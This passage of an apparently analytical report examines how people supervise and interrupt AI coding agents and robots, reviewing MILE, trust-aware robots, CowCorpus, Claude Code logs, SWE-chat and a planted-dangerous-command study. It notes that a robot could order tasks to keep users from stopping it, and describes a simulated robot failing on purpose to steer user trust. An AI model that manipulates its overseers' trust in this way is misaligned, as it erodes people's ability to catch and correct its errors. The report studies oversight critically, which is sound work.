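The models described so far calculate when a user should interrupt. To predict when a particular person will interrupt, a developer has to estimate her costs and beliefs from a record of her behaviour. The record lists the agent's steps and marks the ones where she interrupted. It doesn't show what she expected the agent to do, or whether she was watching.

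### From a threshold to a probability

MILE (model-based intervention learning), the model in which Korkmaz and Bıyık use a constant c for the effort of intervening, predicts when a person will take over from a robot. She has to decide before she sees the robot's next movement, so she relies on her mental model of it. The calculation has four steps:

1. The person has in mind an action she would take herself. She is noisily rational, so it is usually a good one.
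2. Her mental model gives a probability to each action the robot might take. The average value of these actions is what she expects from the robot.
3. She subtracts this average from the value of her own action, which gives the difference between the two.
4. She intervenes with probability Φ(difference − c), where c is the effort of intervening and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

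If her own action is better by 1, she intervenes with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69 when c = 0.5, and Φ(−1) = 0.16 when c = 2.

This is the interruption threshold with noise added. In the running example, let p be the probability of divergence according to the user's mental model. She expects 10 − 50p minutes from the agent, and keeping the files is worth 0, so the difference is 50p − 10. Subtracting c = 2 gives 50p − 12, which is zero at the threshold derived earlier, p = 0.24, where she interrupts half the time. The probability that she interrupts is Φ((50p − 12)/σ), where σ is the spread of the noise. A smaller σ makes this probability change more sharply around the threshold. With σ = 10 minutes, she interrupts 24% of the time at p = 0.1 and 90% of the time at p = 0.5.

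#### How the robot learns from it

The robot doesn't have the value that the person assigns to each action, but MILE doesn't need it. If a noisily rational person would choose one action 80% of the time and another 20%, they must value the first more by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. MILE can therefore replace every difference in value with a difference between the logarithms of two probabilities.

It trains two neural networks together. One predicts what the person would do and also serves as the robot's new policy. The other represents her mental model of the robot. Training adjusts both networks until the predicted interventions match the recorded ones, and also fits the policy to the actions she took while in control. Each step without an intervention is also weak evidence that the action she expected from the robot was nearly as good as her own.

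#### Results

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE in simulation, on a lunar landing game and three robot-arm tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button). Given the same number of interventions as other methods, it did best or tied for best on all four. In a longer test on the drawer and the peg, it matched the simulated expert's success rate within ten rounds and then surpassed it. The simulated experts used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, so these results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether people do behave that way.

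Next, a real person supervised a robot arm that had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a wooden box. The arm started with a policy that could not complete the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the rival methods improved little.

To test the predictions directly, the study then had ten participants supervise the same task. They intervened about 30–40% of the time, so a rule that always predicted "no intervention" would have been 60–70% accurate. MILE beat both this rule and a neural network that learned from earlier rounds without modelling the person's reasoning.

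The formula uses only the current state, although people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. As reported earlier, people took over after progress had stalled, which suggests that earlier states matter too. MILE also assumes that people have an accurate mental model of the agent. That was reasonable for participants who had just watched three of the robot's attempts, but it is less so for someone using a coding agent for the first time.

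Korkmaz and Bıyık set c and σ by hand for each task, so these values do not measure the effort of picking up the controller. In the simulations, they tuned c to keep interventions below 30%. For the block task, they used c = 70 and σ = 100, which implies that a person who saw no difference between her action and the robot's would still take over with probability Φ(−0.7) = 0.24.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

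Estimating c from the record would be difficult in any case. Suppose a log shows that a user interrupts 24% of deletions of a certain kind. With σ = 10 as before, three very different users would each produce that figure.

| User | Her probability of divergence | Cost of interrupting | Share of deletions she watches | Share she interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.1 | 2 minutes | 100% | 24% |
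| Reluctant | 0.3 | 12 minutes | 100% | 24% |
| Inattentive | 0.3 | 2 minutes | 39% | 24% |

The formula depends only on 50p − c, so raising p by 0.2 and c by 10 leaves its result unchanged. A longer log of the same kind of deletion wouldn't help tell these users apart. A developer would want to treat them differently, because an easier stop button would help the reluctant user, but the trusting one needs to know how often the agent goes wrong, and the inattentive one might need a reminder to look.

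Economists call this an *identification problem*, because the data can't show which explanation is right. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. He considers six kinds of proposer, who are either selfish or fair and hold one of three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer an even split, but two of those four are selfish, so an even offer doesn't show that the proposer cares about fairness.

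More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation could not work out what she wants without assuming something about how she chooses. Favouring simple explanations does not solve this, because a person who always picks the best option for her goal behaves exactly like one who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst option for it, and the two explanations are about equally simple. (Wängberg and colleagues relied on the same equivalence in their analysis of the off-switch game.) MILE avoids the problem by assuming that the human is a noisy expert, an assumption that no record of her behaviour could confirm by itself.

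#### Data that would separate the explanations

A developer can tell the three users apart by changing the situation. The table shows how often each would interrupt if she knew a divergent deletion would lose her 80 minutes instead of 40, and how often each would stop a deletion that is obviously divergent to anyone who looks.

| User | Original deletion | Damage doubled | Plainly divergent deletion |
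|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 24% | 38% | nearly 100% |
| Reluctant | 24% | 69% | nearly 100% |
| Inattentive | 24% | 37% | 39% |

Doubling the damage identifies the reluctant user, who already thought divergence fairly likely, while the plainly divergent deletion identifies the inattentive user. A developer could plant such deletions in a test project where they would do no harm.

The developer could also ask the user about her beliefs. Manski recommends asking people for their beliefs as probabilities, and allowing a range if they are unsure. A coding tool could occasionally ask the user how likely she thinks she is to want to undo the next step. Her answer gives p directly, which leaves fewer unknowns to estimate from her behaviour. But the question may make her look more carefully than she otherwise would.

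Attention can also fade during a session. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this research to Mackworth's laboratory studies from 1948 onwards, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched. A falling hit rate can result from lower sensitivity or a stricter decision criterion, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that false alarms can be used to distinguish the two.

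Suppose a supervisor's hit rate falls from 80% to 60%, and her false-alarm rate was 10% at the start. If she has only become stricter about when to stop the agent, false alarms should fall to about 3%. If she has lost sensitivity instead, they should rise to about 24%. The log should therefore record which stops turned out to be unnecessary, so that false alarms can be counted. Even then, the two explanations are hard to tell apart if there were almost no false alarms at the start, because the rate can't fall much further.

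#### An experiment with planned failures

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) planned the robot's mistakes, so they knew exactly which actions were wrong. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes into holes, and pushed the arm when they thought it needed correcting. Half of them saw an unreliable robot, with failures planned in 48 trials, and the other half saw one with failures planned in only 16.

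The paper reports that people missed 11.3% of the unreliable robot's failures and 2.8% of the reliable robot's. The difference is surprising, since one might expect people to watch a trusted robot less critically. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

However, these figures conflict with others in the paper. Missing 11.3% of the unreliable robot's 48 failures would leave about 5.4 failures uncorrected, along with nearly all of its 16 successes. About a quarter of the uncorrected trials would then be failures, but the paper reports 4.1%. For the reliable robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the paper reports 7.1%. The numbers fit closely if the paper swapped the labels of the two measures. In that case, people would have missed 4.1% of the unreliable robot's failures and 7.1% of the reliable robot's,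 as the trust hypothesis predicts.

On this reading, trials that people left alone were still more likely to be failures with the unreliable robot (11.3%) than with the reliable one (2.8%), mainly because the unreliable robot failed three times as often overall. A program that treats every uncorrected action as approved will therefore learn more mistakes from an unreliable robot, even if people supervise that robot more vigilantly.

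Another result doesn't depend on those labels. When the robot moved efficiently towards its target, people corrected the reliable version with 14% of its path left and the unreliable one with 5% left. People's tolerance seems to depend on the robot's past performance, whereas MILE uses the same c throughout a task.

### A robot that estimates the user's trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) models how a robot's past performance changes the user's behaviour. The robot infers how much the user trusts it from whether they stop it, and uses this to choose its next move.

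The robot and the user clear a table that holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for an object, and the user either lets it continue or picks up the object herself. Picking it up herself is worth 0.

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| User should intervene if the chance of failure is above | never | 33% | 25% |

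The last row applies the threshold formula with c = 0. For the glass, it is 3/(3 + 9).

#### How the model works

To fit the model, Chen and colleagues showed videos of the robot to 222 people online, who decided at each step whether to intervene and rated their trust from 1 to 7. The model has two parts:

- A rule for how trust changes. The new level is a multiple of the old level plus a constant, with some random variation, and both numbers depend on what has just happened. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, with a bigger drop if trust had been high.
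- A rule for behaviour. Trust determines the user's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with the object, and she then makes a noisily rational choice.

The robot can't observe trust, so it assigns a probability to each of the seven levels and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two levels, low and high, and that the robot starts by assigning each a probability of 50%. Suppose also that a user with low trust stops the robot from taking the glass 60% of the time, and a user with high trust 10% of the time. If the user stops it, the probability of low trust rises to 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.4/1.3, or about 31%.

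The robot then plans several moves ahead, taking into account how each move will affect the user's trust. It takes the bottles first, because the user has no reason to stop it, and leaves the glass until last. A robot that ignores trust starts with the glass, which has the highest reward.

#### What happened

Chen and colleagues tested the two robots with 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory. The trust-based robot earned significantly more in both settings because people stopped it less often.

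| Reduction in interventions with the trust-based robot | Online | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 54% | 100% |
| Glass | 31% | 71% |

Both robots always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary and having fewer was always better. An unreliable robot could use the same tactic to keep a user from stopping it when they should. A coding agent that has correctly deleted ten temporary folders has given little evidence about whether it should delete a database.

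The experiments support the choice of order more than they support trust as the explanation. Average trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues also fitted the behaviour rule with and without trust. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the data, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without. But the version with trust has at least three more adjustable parameters. The Akaike information criterion, a standard correction for extra parameters, deducts one point for each, which removes practically all of the advantage.

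Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time, so the team does better if the user intervenes. The robot first reaches for the can to test her trust. If she lets it continue, it deliberately fails with the bottles to make her more likely to stop it when it reaches for the glass. This strategy earned an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. The failures serve as a warning, but a user who later learned that they were deliberate might not trust the robot's other signals, and a robot that could describe the risk would not need to fail on purpose.

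### CowCorpus and the users of web agents

Unlike the table-clearing task, which has five decisions and known payoffs, ordinary web tasks have no fixed length or payoff table, so researchers have to infer what matters from people's behaviour. *CowCorpus*, the data set behind *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, records 20 people working with a web agent on 400 tasks. Everyone did the same ten standard tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choice. The agent was a browser extension that ran on the language model GPT-4o and highlighted each proposed action. Users could let it proceed, pause it or take over at any time.

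The participants were 20 to 30 years old and already familiar with AI agents. They could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the data may contain fewer failed or frustrating sessions than ordinary use would.

#### Why and how they intervened

The paper identifies three broad reasons for intervening:

- **Errors.** The agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or repeated the same useless step.
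- **Preferences.** The agent ignored a stated requirement, such as shoes under $100, or the user had left something out. Some users realised that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw what the agent was choosing.
- **Difficult websites.** The user took over to solve a captcha, operate a complicated menu or keep control of a risky step.

The toothpaste case fits poorly with most of the models in this report, which assume that the user knows what she wants from the start. Watching the agent helped this user find out what she wanted, so an agent that had asked about her preferences beforehand might have received an incomplete answer.

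The researchers measured how often each user intervened, how many steps the user took relative to the agent, how late in the task the user acted, and how often the user handed control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the users into four groups based on these measures.

| Style | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely intervenes and lets the agent finish most tasks |
| Hands-on | Intervenes often, fairly late, and sometimes hands control back |
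| Collaborative | Intervenes selectively and early, then hands control back |
| Takeover | Intervenes rarely and late, then usually finishes the task herself |

The researchers told the algorithm to find four groups, so the 20 users average only five per group. The styles describe how users behaved but don't explain why. A hands-off user might trust the agent, find intervening tiresome or be looking at something else.

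#### The base-rate trap

The researchers next trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. They left out the hands-off group, whose data contained no interventions. The remaining data had about one step with an intervention for every seven without. At that ratio, a program that always predicts "no" is right 7/8 = 87.5% of the time but never identifies an intervention. This is the *base-rate trap*, in which a useless predictor looks accurate because the event is rare.

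In the test set, interventions were slightly more common, and always predicting "no" was 85.3% accurate. The best trained model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, had the same accuracy. Its *recall*, the share of real interventions it predicted, was 21.6%, and its *precision*, the share of its predicted interventions that were real, was 50%. These rates correspond to 16 flagged steps out of 251, of which eight were real interventions. The eight correct flags and eight false alarms cancel out, so the model is exactly as accurate as always predicting "no".

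The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is in percentage points, measured against the same models before training. Untrained Gemma was 23.9% accurate because it predicted an intervention at nearly every step. The trained model is clearly more selective, but the gain in accuracy makes its predictions seem better than they are.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure if the two kinds of error cause different losses. Suppose the agent asks the user whenever the predictor flags a step, answering takes her one minute, and without being asked she would have intervened too late to prevent the damage. The table gives the total minutes saved over the 251 test steps.

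| Predictor | Steps flagged | Real interventions found | Accuracy | If each one found saves 38 minutes | If each one found saves 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Trained Gemma | 16 | 8 | 85.3% | 288 | 24 |
| Untrained Gemma | 222 | 34 | 23.9% | 1,070 | −52 |
| Always flags | 251 | 37 | 14.7% | 1,155 | −66 |

With the stakes of the running example, asking at every step is the most useful policy, even though it is the least accurate predictor. When each catch saves only 5 minutes, the trained model is best. Five minutes is probably the more realistic figure for most web searches, but it may not be for deleting files or making payments.

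#### Predictions for each style

The researchers also trained a separate version of a smaller model on each of the three remaining groups. Each version generally predicted its own group best, but the version trained on hands-on users did better on the takeover group than the group's own version. Takeover users had supplied only 11 interventions in 131 steps, which is very little to learn from.

Leaving out the hands-off group makes sense for training a model to recognise interventions, but it limits what the results show. A developer can't tell in advance whether a new user will be hands-off, and a predictor trained on the other groups would expect too many interventions from a user who is. If hands-off users made up a quarter of all steps, the overall rate would fall from one in eight to about one in eleven. Their silence is also the hardest to interpret.

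#### The live study

Finally, the researchers put the trained predictors into the browser extension, which then asked for the user's involvement only when an intervention seemed likely. They invited the original 20 participants back, but only four took part, so they recruited 12 new people. On a six-question questionnaire, these 16 users gave ratings 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had given the earlier version. For example, agreement that the agent made the task faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

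The improvement is encouraging, but the study doesn't show that the predictions caused it. The researchers did not assign people to the two versions at random, and the 12 newcomers had never used the old one. The new version also changed how often the agent involved the user. An agent that asked just as often, but at random moments, might have received similar ratings, much as randomly placed checks did nearly as well as optimised ones in the simulation described earlier. A comparison with such an agent would test whether the predictions mattered. Ratings are also a poor measure of missed errors, since a user who hasn't noticed an agent's mistakes may be pleased that it rarely bothers her.

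### Checks for a fitted model

#### New users

A developer should test the model on people whose data was not used to fit it. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* divided its data by task, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test sets. A model can then do well by learning the habits of particular users. It would be better to train on all users but one, predict the remaining user's interruptions, and repeat this for every user. The developer should also report the results for each user, because a good average may hide someone for whom the model fails completely.

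#### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the user intervenes. For example, the user should intervene in about 20% of the steps to which the model gives a 20% chance of intervention. Calibration matters because an agent that asks the user when the chance of intervention exceeds a threshold needs a reliable probability, not just a yes-or-no prediction.

Checking calibration takes a lot of data. If the true intervention rate is 20%, the observed rate over 50 steps could easily fall anywhere between about 9% and 31%. The CowCorpus test set has only 37 interventions, too few for a detailed check. Calibration is also not enough. If people intervened at one step in eight, a model that gave every step a probability of 12.5% would be perfectly calibrated, but the agent could not use it to decide when to ask.

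Even a calibrated model predicts what the user will do, which may differ from what she should do. If she misses 40% of divergent deletions, an accurate model of her will predict that she won't intervene in those cases. An agent that asks only when it expects her to intervene would then make those deletions without asking. To decide when to ask, the agent also needs an estimate of divergence that doesn't come from her interventions.

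#### Timing

A prediction one step too early lowers accuracy as much as one ten steps too early. The CowCorpus researchers therefore devised a Perfect Timing Score, which rewards a prediction at the exact step of an intervention and subtracts a penalty for each earlier false alarm, equal to 0.2 times the square of its distance in steps. A correct prediction with one false alarm two steps earlier scores about 0.75 out of 1, and one with a false alarm three steps earlier scores about 0.42. Trained Gemma averaged 0.303, only slightly above the 0.293 of Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model without that training. Always predicting an intervention scored 0.151.

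A model scores well by matching when the user interrupted, which may not be the best time for the agent to ask her a question. If she stops the agent just after it has filled in the wrong form, a question one step earlier would have prevented the mistake, but a prediction at that step counts as a false alarm. A developer who wants to prevent errors should give credit for predictions that come slightly early.

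Another useful check is whether the model's errors depend on earlier steps. If it predicts too few interventions after the agent has been stuck for several steps, the user is probably reacting to the lack of progress, and the model needs the agent's recent history as an input.

#### A changed cost

The most demanding check is to make interrupting more time-consuming and see whether the model predicts the effect. A developer could randomly assign some sessions to a version in which resuming the agent after a stop takes 5 minutes longer. With σ = 10, the model predicts that the trusting and reluctant users described earlier would then interrupt about 12% of deletions instead of 24%, and the inattentive user about 16%. A predictor trained only on web pages and past actions cannot represent the change, so it would still predict 24%.

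The same experiment lets the developer measure σ in minutes. If 5 extra minutes reduce interruptions from 24% to 12% for a user who watches everything, σ must be about 10 minutes. The developer can then use the effect of higher stakes to separate the user's beliefs from her costs. The agent should behave the same way throughout, because if it also reacts to the new cost, the user will partly be responding to the change in the agent.

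## What people do when they supervise agents

Logs from coding agents cover far more supervision than any laboratory study, but nobody designed those sessions to test a model of interruption. Smaller experiments, some with planted mistakes and some with robots, provide some of the missing evidence.

### Automatic approval and interruptions rise together

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, so users could veto any action. They could also switch to full automatic approval and stop the agent while it worked. Experienced users switched to automatic approval more often than less experienced users, and they also stopped the agent more often.

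| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

The first row compares users who have had fewer than 50 sessions with users who have had about 750. In the second row, the newer users have had about 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. It ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

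The two trends are consistent if users keep watching the agent after they turn on automatic approval. Anthropic explains that users change how they supervise. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so she rarely has to stop the agent halfway, while a user who lets commands run has to rely on stopping it. As in the earlier example of periodic checks, switching to automatic approval saves time if errors are uncommon and recoverable.

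The numbers allow a rough test of this explanation. Suppose that experience changes only how often people choose automatic approval, and that sessions of both kinds have equally many turns. Let users interrupt a% of turns when they approve each action and b% when they don't. Then

0.8a + 0.2b = 5 and 0.6a + 0.4b = 9,

which gives a = 1 and b = 21. For the change of mode to explain the whole rise, users would have to interrupt 21 times as often under automatic approval. That is possible, but it is a large difference, and other causes probably contribute. Separate interruption rates for the two modes would settle the matter, but Anthropic reports only the combined rate.

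The company mentions some of these other causes itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which raises the probability p that an action is divergent. They may have become better at noticing trouble, which raises their hit rate. They may also have learned to redirect the agent quickly, which lowers the cost c of interrupting. All three would increase interruptions, so the total number of interruptions doesn't show which of them are responsible.

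Experience may not explain why long-term users supervise differently. People who reach 750 sessions are the ones who kept using the product, and they may have differed from those who stopped from the start. Following the same people over time would remove that problem, but their tasks would still change. The logs also don't show which interruptions were justified, or whether a user who approved everything and never interrupted was looking at the screen.

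A change to Claude Code has created something closer to an experiment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans start in "auto mode" from 14 August 2026. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, instead of asking the user for approval. If the approval mode drives interruptions, new users should now interrupt more often than new users did a year ago. The comparison would be imperfect, because blocking some bad actions also leaves users with less to interrupt.

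Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A lower p should reduce interventions. This fall doesn't contradict the rise among experienced customers, because it is measured per session instead of per turn.

Anthropic estimates that, on tasks run through its developer interface, people took some part in 87% of agents' actions when the task was very simple and 67% when it was highly complex. This drop is less expected, since a user who judged each action separately would presumably check more often when the work was harder. But complex tasks have more steps, and checking every one soon takes more time than the errors would waste. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving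 a person when they did not.

### Most corrections come after the agent has finished

Independent data suggests that stopping an agent midway is a small part of how developers correct it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public software projects. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They pushed back in their next message on another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

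So for every interruption there were about ten complaints after the fact. This may reflect how easily mistakes can be undone rather than poor supervision. If the user in the running example could undo the deletion in 3 minutes instead of 40, the interruption threshold would rise from 0.24 to 12/13, or about 0.92, and a one-minute inspection beforehand would never be worthwhile. Most edits to code under version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file, are about that easy to undo. Users also have little time to react, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic.

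In SWE-chat, one turn in a thousand lasts almost an hour, and an early mistake in such a turn can spoil a lot of work. A single interruption rate for all turns doesn't show whether users watch these longest turns more closely.

Users also correct the agent by deleting its code. They deleted 29.8% of the code that agents wrote, and 59.4% ended up in their saved versions. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote practically all of the saved code, compared with 55.9% where people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better work from the agent or less scrutiny by the user. Vibe-coded changes introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote, which favours less scrutiny as the explanation, although the tasks may also have differed.

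The developers in SWE-chat had all chosen to publish their sessions, so they are probably early adopters and may be unusually careful about what they type. A language model, first checked against human labels, sorted the messages into corrections, rejections and failure reports, but the interruption rate does not depend on this classification.

#### Reasons for stopping

Anthropic had its language model, Claude, read 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 turns that the agent ended itself, and group the reasons. The most common reasons are below.

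| Why users interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing access, such as a password | 12% |
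| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before an action | 11% |

Only the first reason in the left column clearly matches the models' divergent action. In the third and fourth rows, the user stops an agent that may be doing nothing wrong, because its next action is no longer worth much to her. The threshold formula represents this with a low g. A program that treats every interruption as a sign of an error would misclassify these cases.

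Changed requirements are harder to fit in, because the user wanted the action when the agent began it. The listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions, and Claude inferred them from transcripts without asking the users.

#### How often agents ask

The right column is relevant to the off-switch models, in which an uncertain agent waits for the user's decision. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions did. This fits an agent that asks when it is uncertain. Anthropic warns that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that product features may account for some of the stops.

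In SWE-chat, by contrast, agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. About 69% of its data comes from Claude Code, so a different mix of agents is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. The two studies may count questions differently, or the developers in SWE-chat may have given more precise instructions, which would leave less to clarify.

Neither study shows that the questions were credible asks. To show that, researchers would need to know how often a question preceded a real problem and whether the question changed the user's mind. Approval requests before an action, the kind of ask that Tong and Garber and colleagues model, make up only 11% of the agent's own stops. The permission prompts built into the software are far more common and carry much less information.

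### Approving without reading

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 3% of the commands should be rejected.

Planting an obviously bad action, as proposed earlier, can help show whether people approve an agent's actions because they agree with them or because they aren't paying attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work with the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

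The testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The software behind auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It let through only 6 that they had refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline resembles the vigilance decrement found in laboratory studies. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the decline could again reflect either a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity. People who reached their fiftieth prompt may also have done so because they approved everything quickly. The comparison with auto mode also lacks false-alarm rates, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

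The testers also had less reason to inspect than developers do, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. They had even less reason than the employee in the earlier example who reviews work for a company. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. The study also comes from the company that was replacing the prompts, so an independent replication would be valuable.

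#### When a quick glance is reasonable

Skimming can be sensible when the commands are routine. Suppose a three-second skim catches 13.6% of divergent commands and raises no false alarms. At the stakes of the running example, skimming is worthwhile once p exceeds about 1%, and it remains the best policy until p reaches about 2.9%. Above that, the one-minute inspection that catches every divergent command is better.

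The result changes when the rare bad command is disastrous. If the damage would take 1,000 minutes to repair, careful reading is better than a glance once p exceeds about 0.1%. A user who spends three seconds on every prompt therefore gives too little attention to the few that matter, which are hard to pick out because the prompts look alike.

Prompts also give the user little information when the agent asks about nearly every action, as with a robot that asks about every shelf in Tong's warehouse. Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This difference fits the idea that people pay more attention to rarer requests, but it could have other causes. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and they may understand a plan better than shell commands.

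Many users have turned off some of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that allow certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts. In the models, a high k has the same effect on a veto.

#### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A survey from outside the company supports the same conclusion. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) questioned 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

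If people followed the calculation for single decisions, they would instead focus on checking commands that take effect at once, such as those that delete data or send a password to another server, because a developer can still reject bad code after the agent has written it. But Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions on its developer interface as irreversible, so most of the commands that people approve with little scrutiny are probably harmless.

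In the survey, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This result is harder to reconcile with the models, because knowing about incidents should raise a user's estimate of p or h and make her check more often. Perhaps the people who hear of incidents are those who use agents most and have grown tired of the prompts, but the survey can't separate that explanation from others.

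The autonomy developers granted also varied more between developers than between activities. A threshold that depended only on the stakes of the task would produce the opposite pattern. Differences in trust, attention or the effort of interrupting therefore seem to matter a good deal, which is a reason to fit models to individual users.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers grant more autonomy. Besides reliability, developers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, and more than half of the responses included such a request. Limiting what an agent can touch and being able to undo its actions both reduce h. Better visibility raises the hit rate of an inspection. All of these answers are self-reports of what people do and want. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers discarded 251 responses that came in too quickly to be trustworthy.

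### What expertise changes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to rate how well users understand the task at hand, rather than how long they have used the product, which is a crude measure of skill. Each prompt set off about five actions by the agent in typical novice sessions and about twelve in expert sessions.

Much of this gap comes from differences in the work. With controls for task type and value, month, the user's occupation and model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert adds 9% to the number of actions, or about 41% in all. In the square-root formula for spacing checks, halving the error rate also lengthens the best interval by about 41%. Experts' more precise instructions might well halve the agent's errors. But the number of actions per prompt is only loosely related to how often someone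 checks, because the agent also helps determine when a turn ends and the user may be watching throughout.

Experts also did better once something had gone wrong. In sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors or failed tests, novices gave up with no code produced 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Verified success in these sessions rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. A takeover or correction helps more when the person knows what to do instead, but most of the models give every interruption the same value.

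However, the ratings are partly circular, because Claude judged users' expertise from how precise their directions were, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. The data therefore can't show whether experts correct agents more often. Users who ask for tests also create the evidence that the study counts as verified success.

#### A robot in a tunnel

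*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the timing and quality of interventions. In the experiment, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. In each tunnel the robot eventually got into difficulty, for example by becoming stuck in a narrow passage. The participant could intervene once, by marking a place for the robot to go. The researchers had recorded the robot's behaviour in advance, so everyone saw the same thing until they intervened. A further simulation then showed how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored afterwards.

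Novices intervened earlier than more experienced operators, who gave the robot time to free itself and stepped in closer to the planned point of failure. One intermediate participant described a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds, because the robot had sometimes solved the problem by then.

This is an optimal stopping problem. A robot standing still in a tunnel wastes time slowly, so waiting loses little. Operators also had another reason to wait, because each could intervene only once and doing so early would leave no intervention for a worse problem. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often people of different skill would intervene if they could do so freely, and it doesn't contradict the finding that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often.

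The robot explored more after help from intermediate and experienced operators than it did alone. After help from novices, the difference was not significant. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help. Late in that run, it mistakenly chose a long passage it had already explored over a shorter new one, and only a few people noticed.

Novices were nonetheless confident, rating their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced operators and 4.2 for intermediates. Only 19 people answered this question, but the pattern matches the finding in *Looks Fine to Me* that confidence is a poor guide to how many defects a person catches. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. If novices can't tell when their help is useful, a request from the robot could give them information they lack.

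The reported tests make differences between the groups appear more certain than they are, because they treat the 108 supervised runs as independent observations even though each of the 27 participants contributed four. The sample also included only five experienced operators.

### Stalled progress and imperfect takeovers

The threshold formula assumes that an interruption reliably ends the harm. In a takeover, the person also has to do better than the agent. *Q-OIL*, which also found that people step in when progress stalls, tested this with eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. They supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, in 24 runs altogether.

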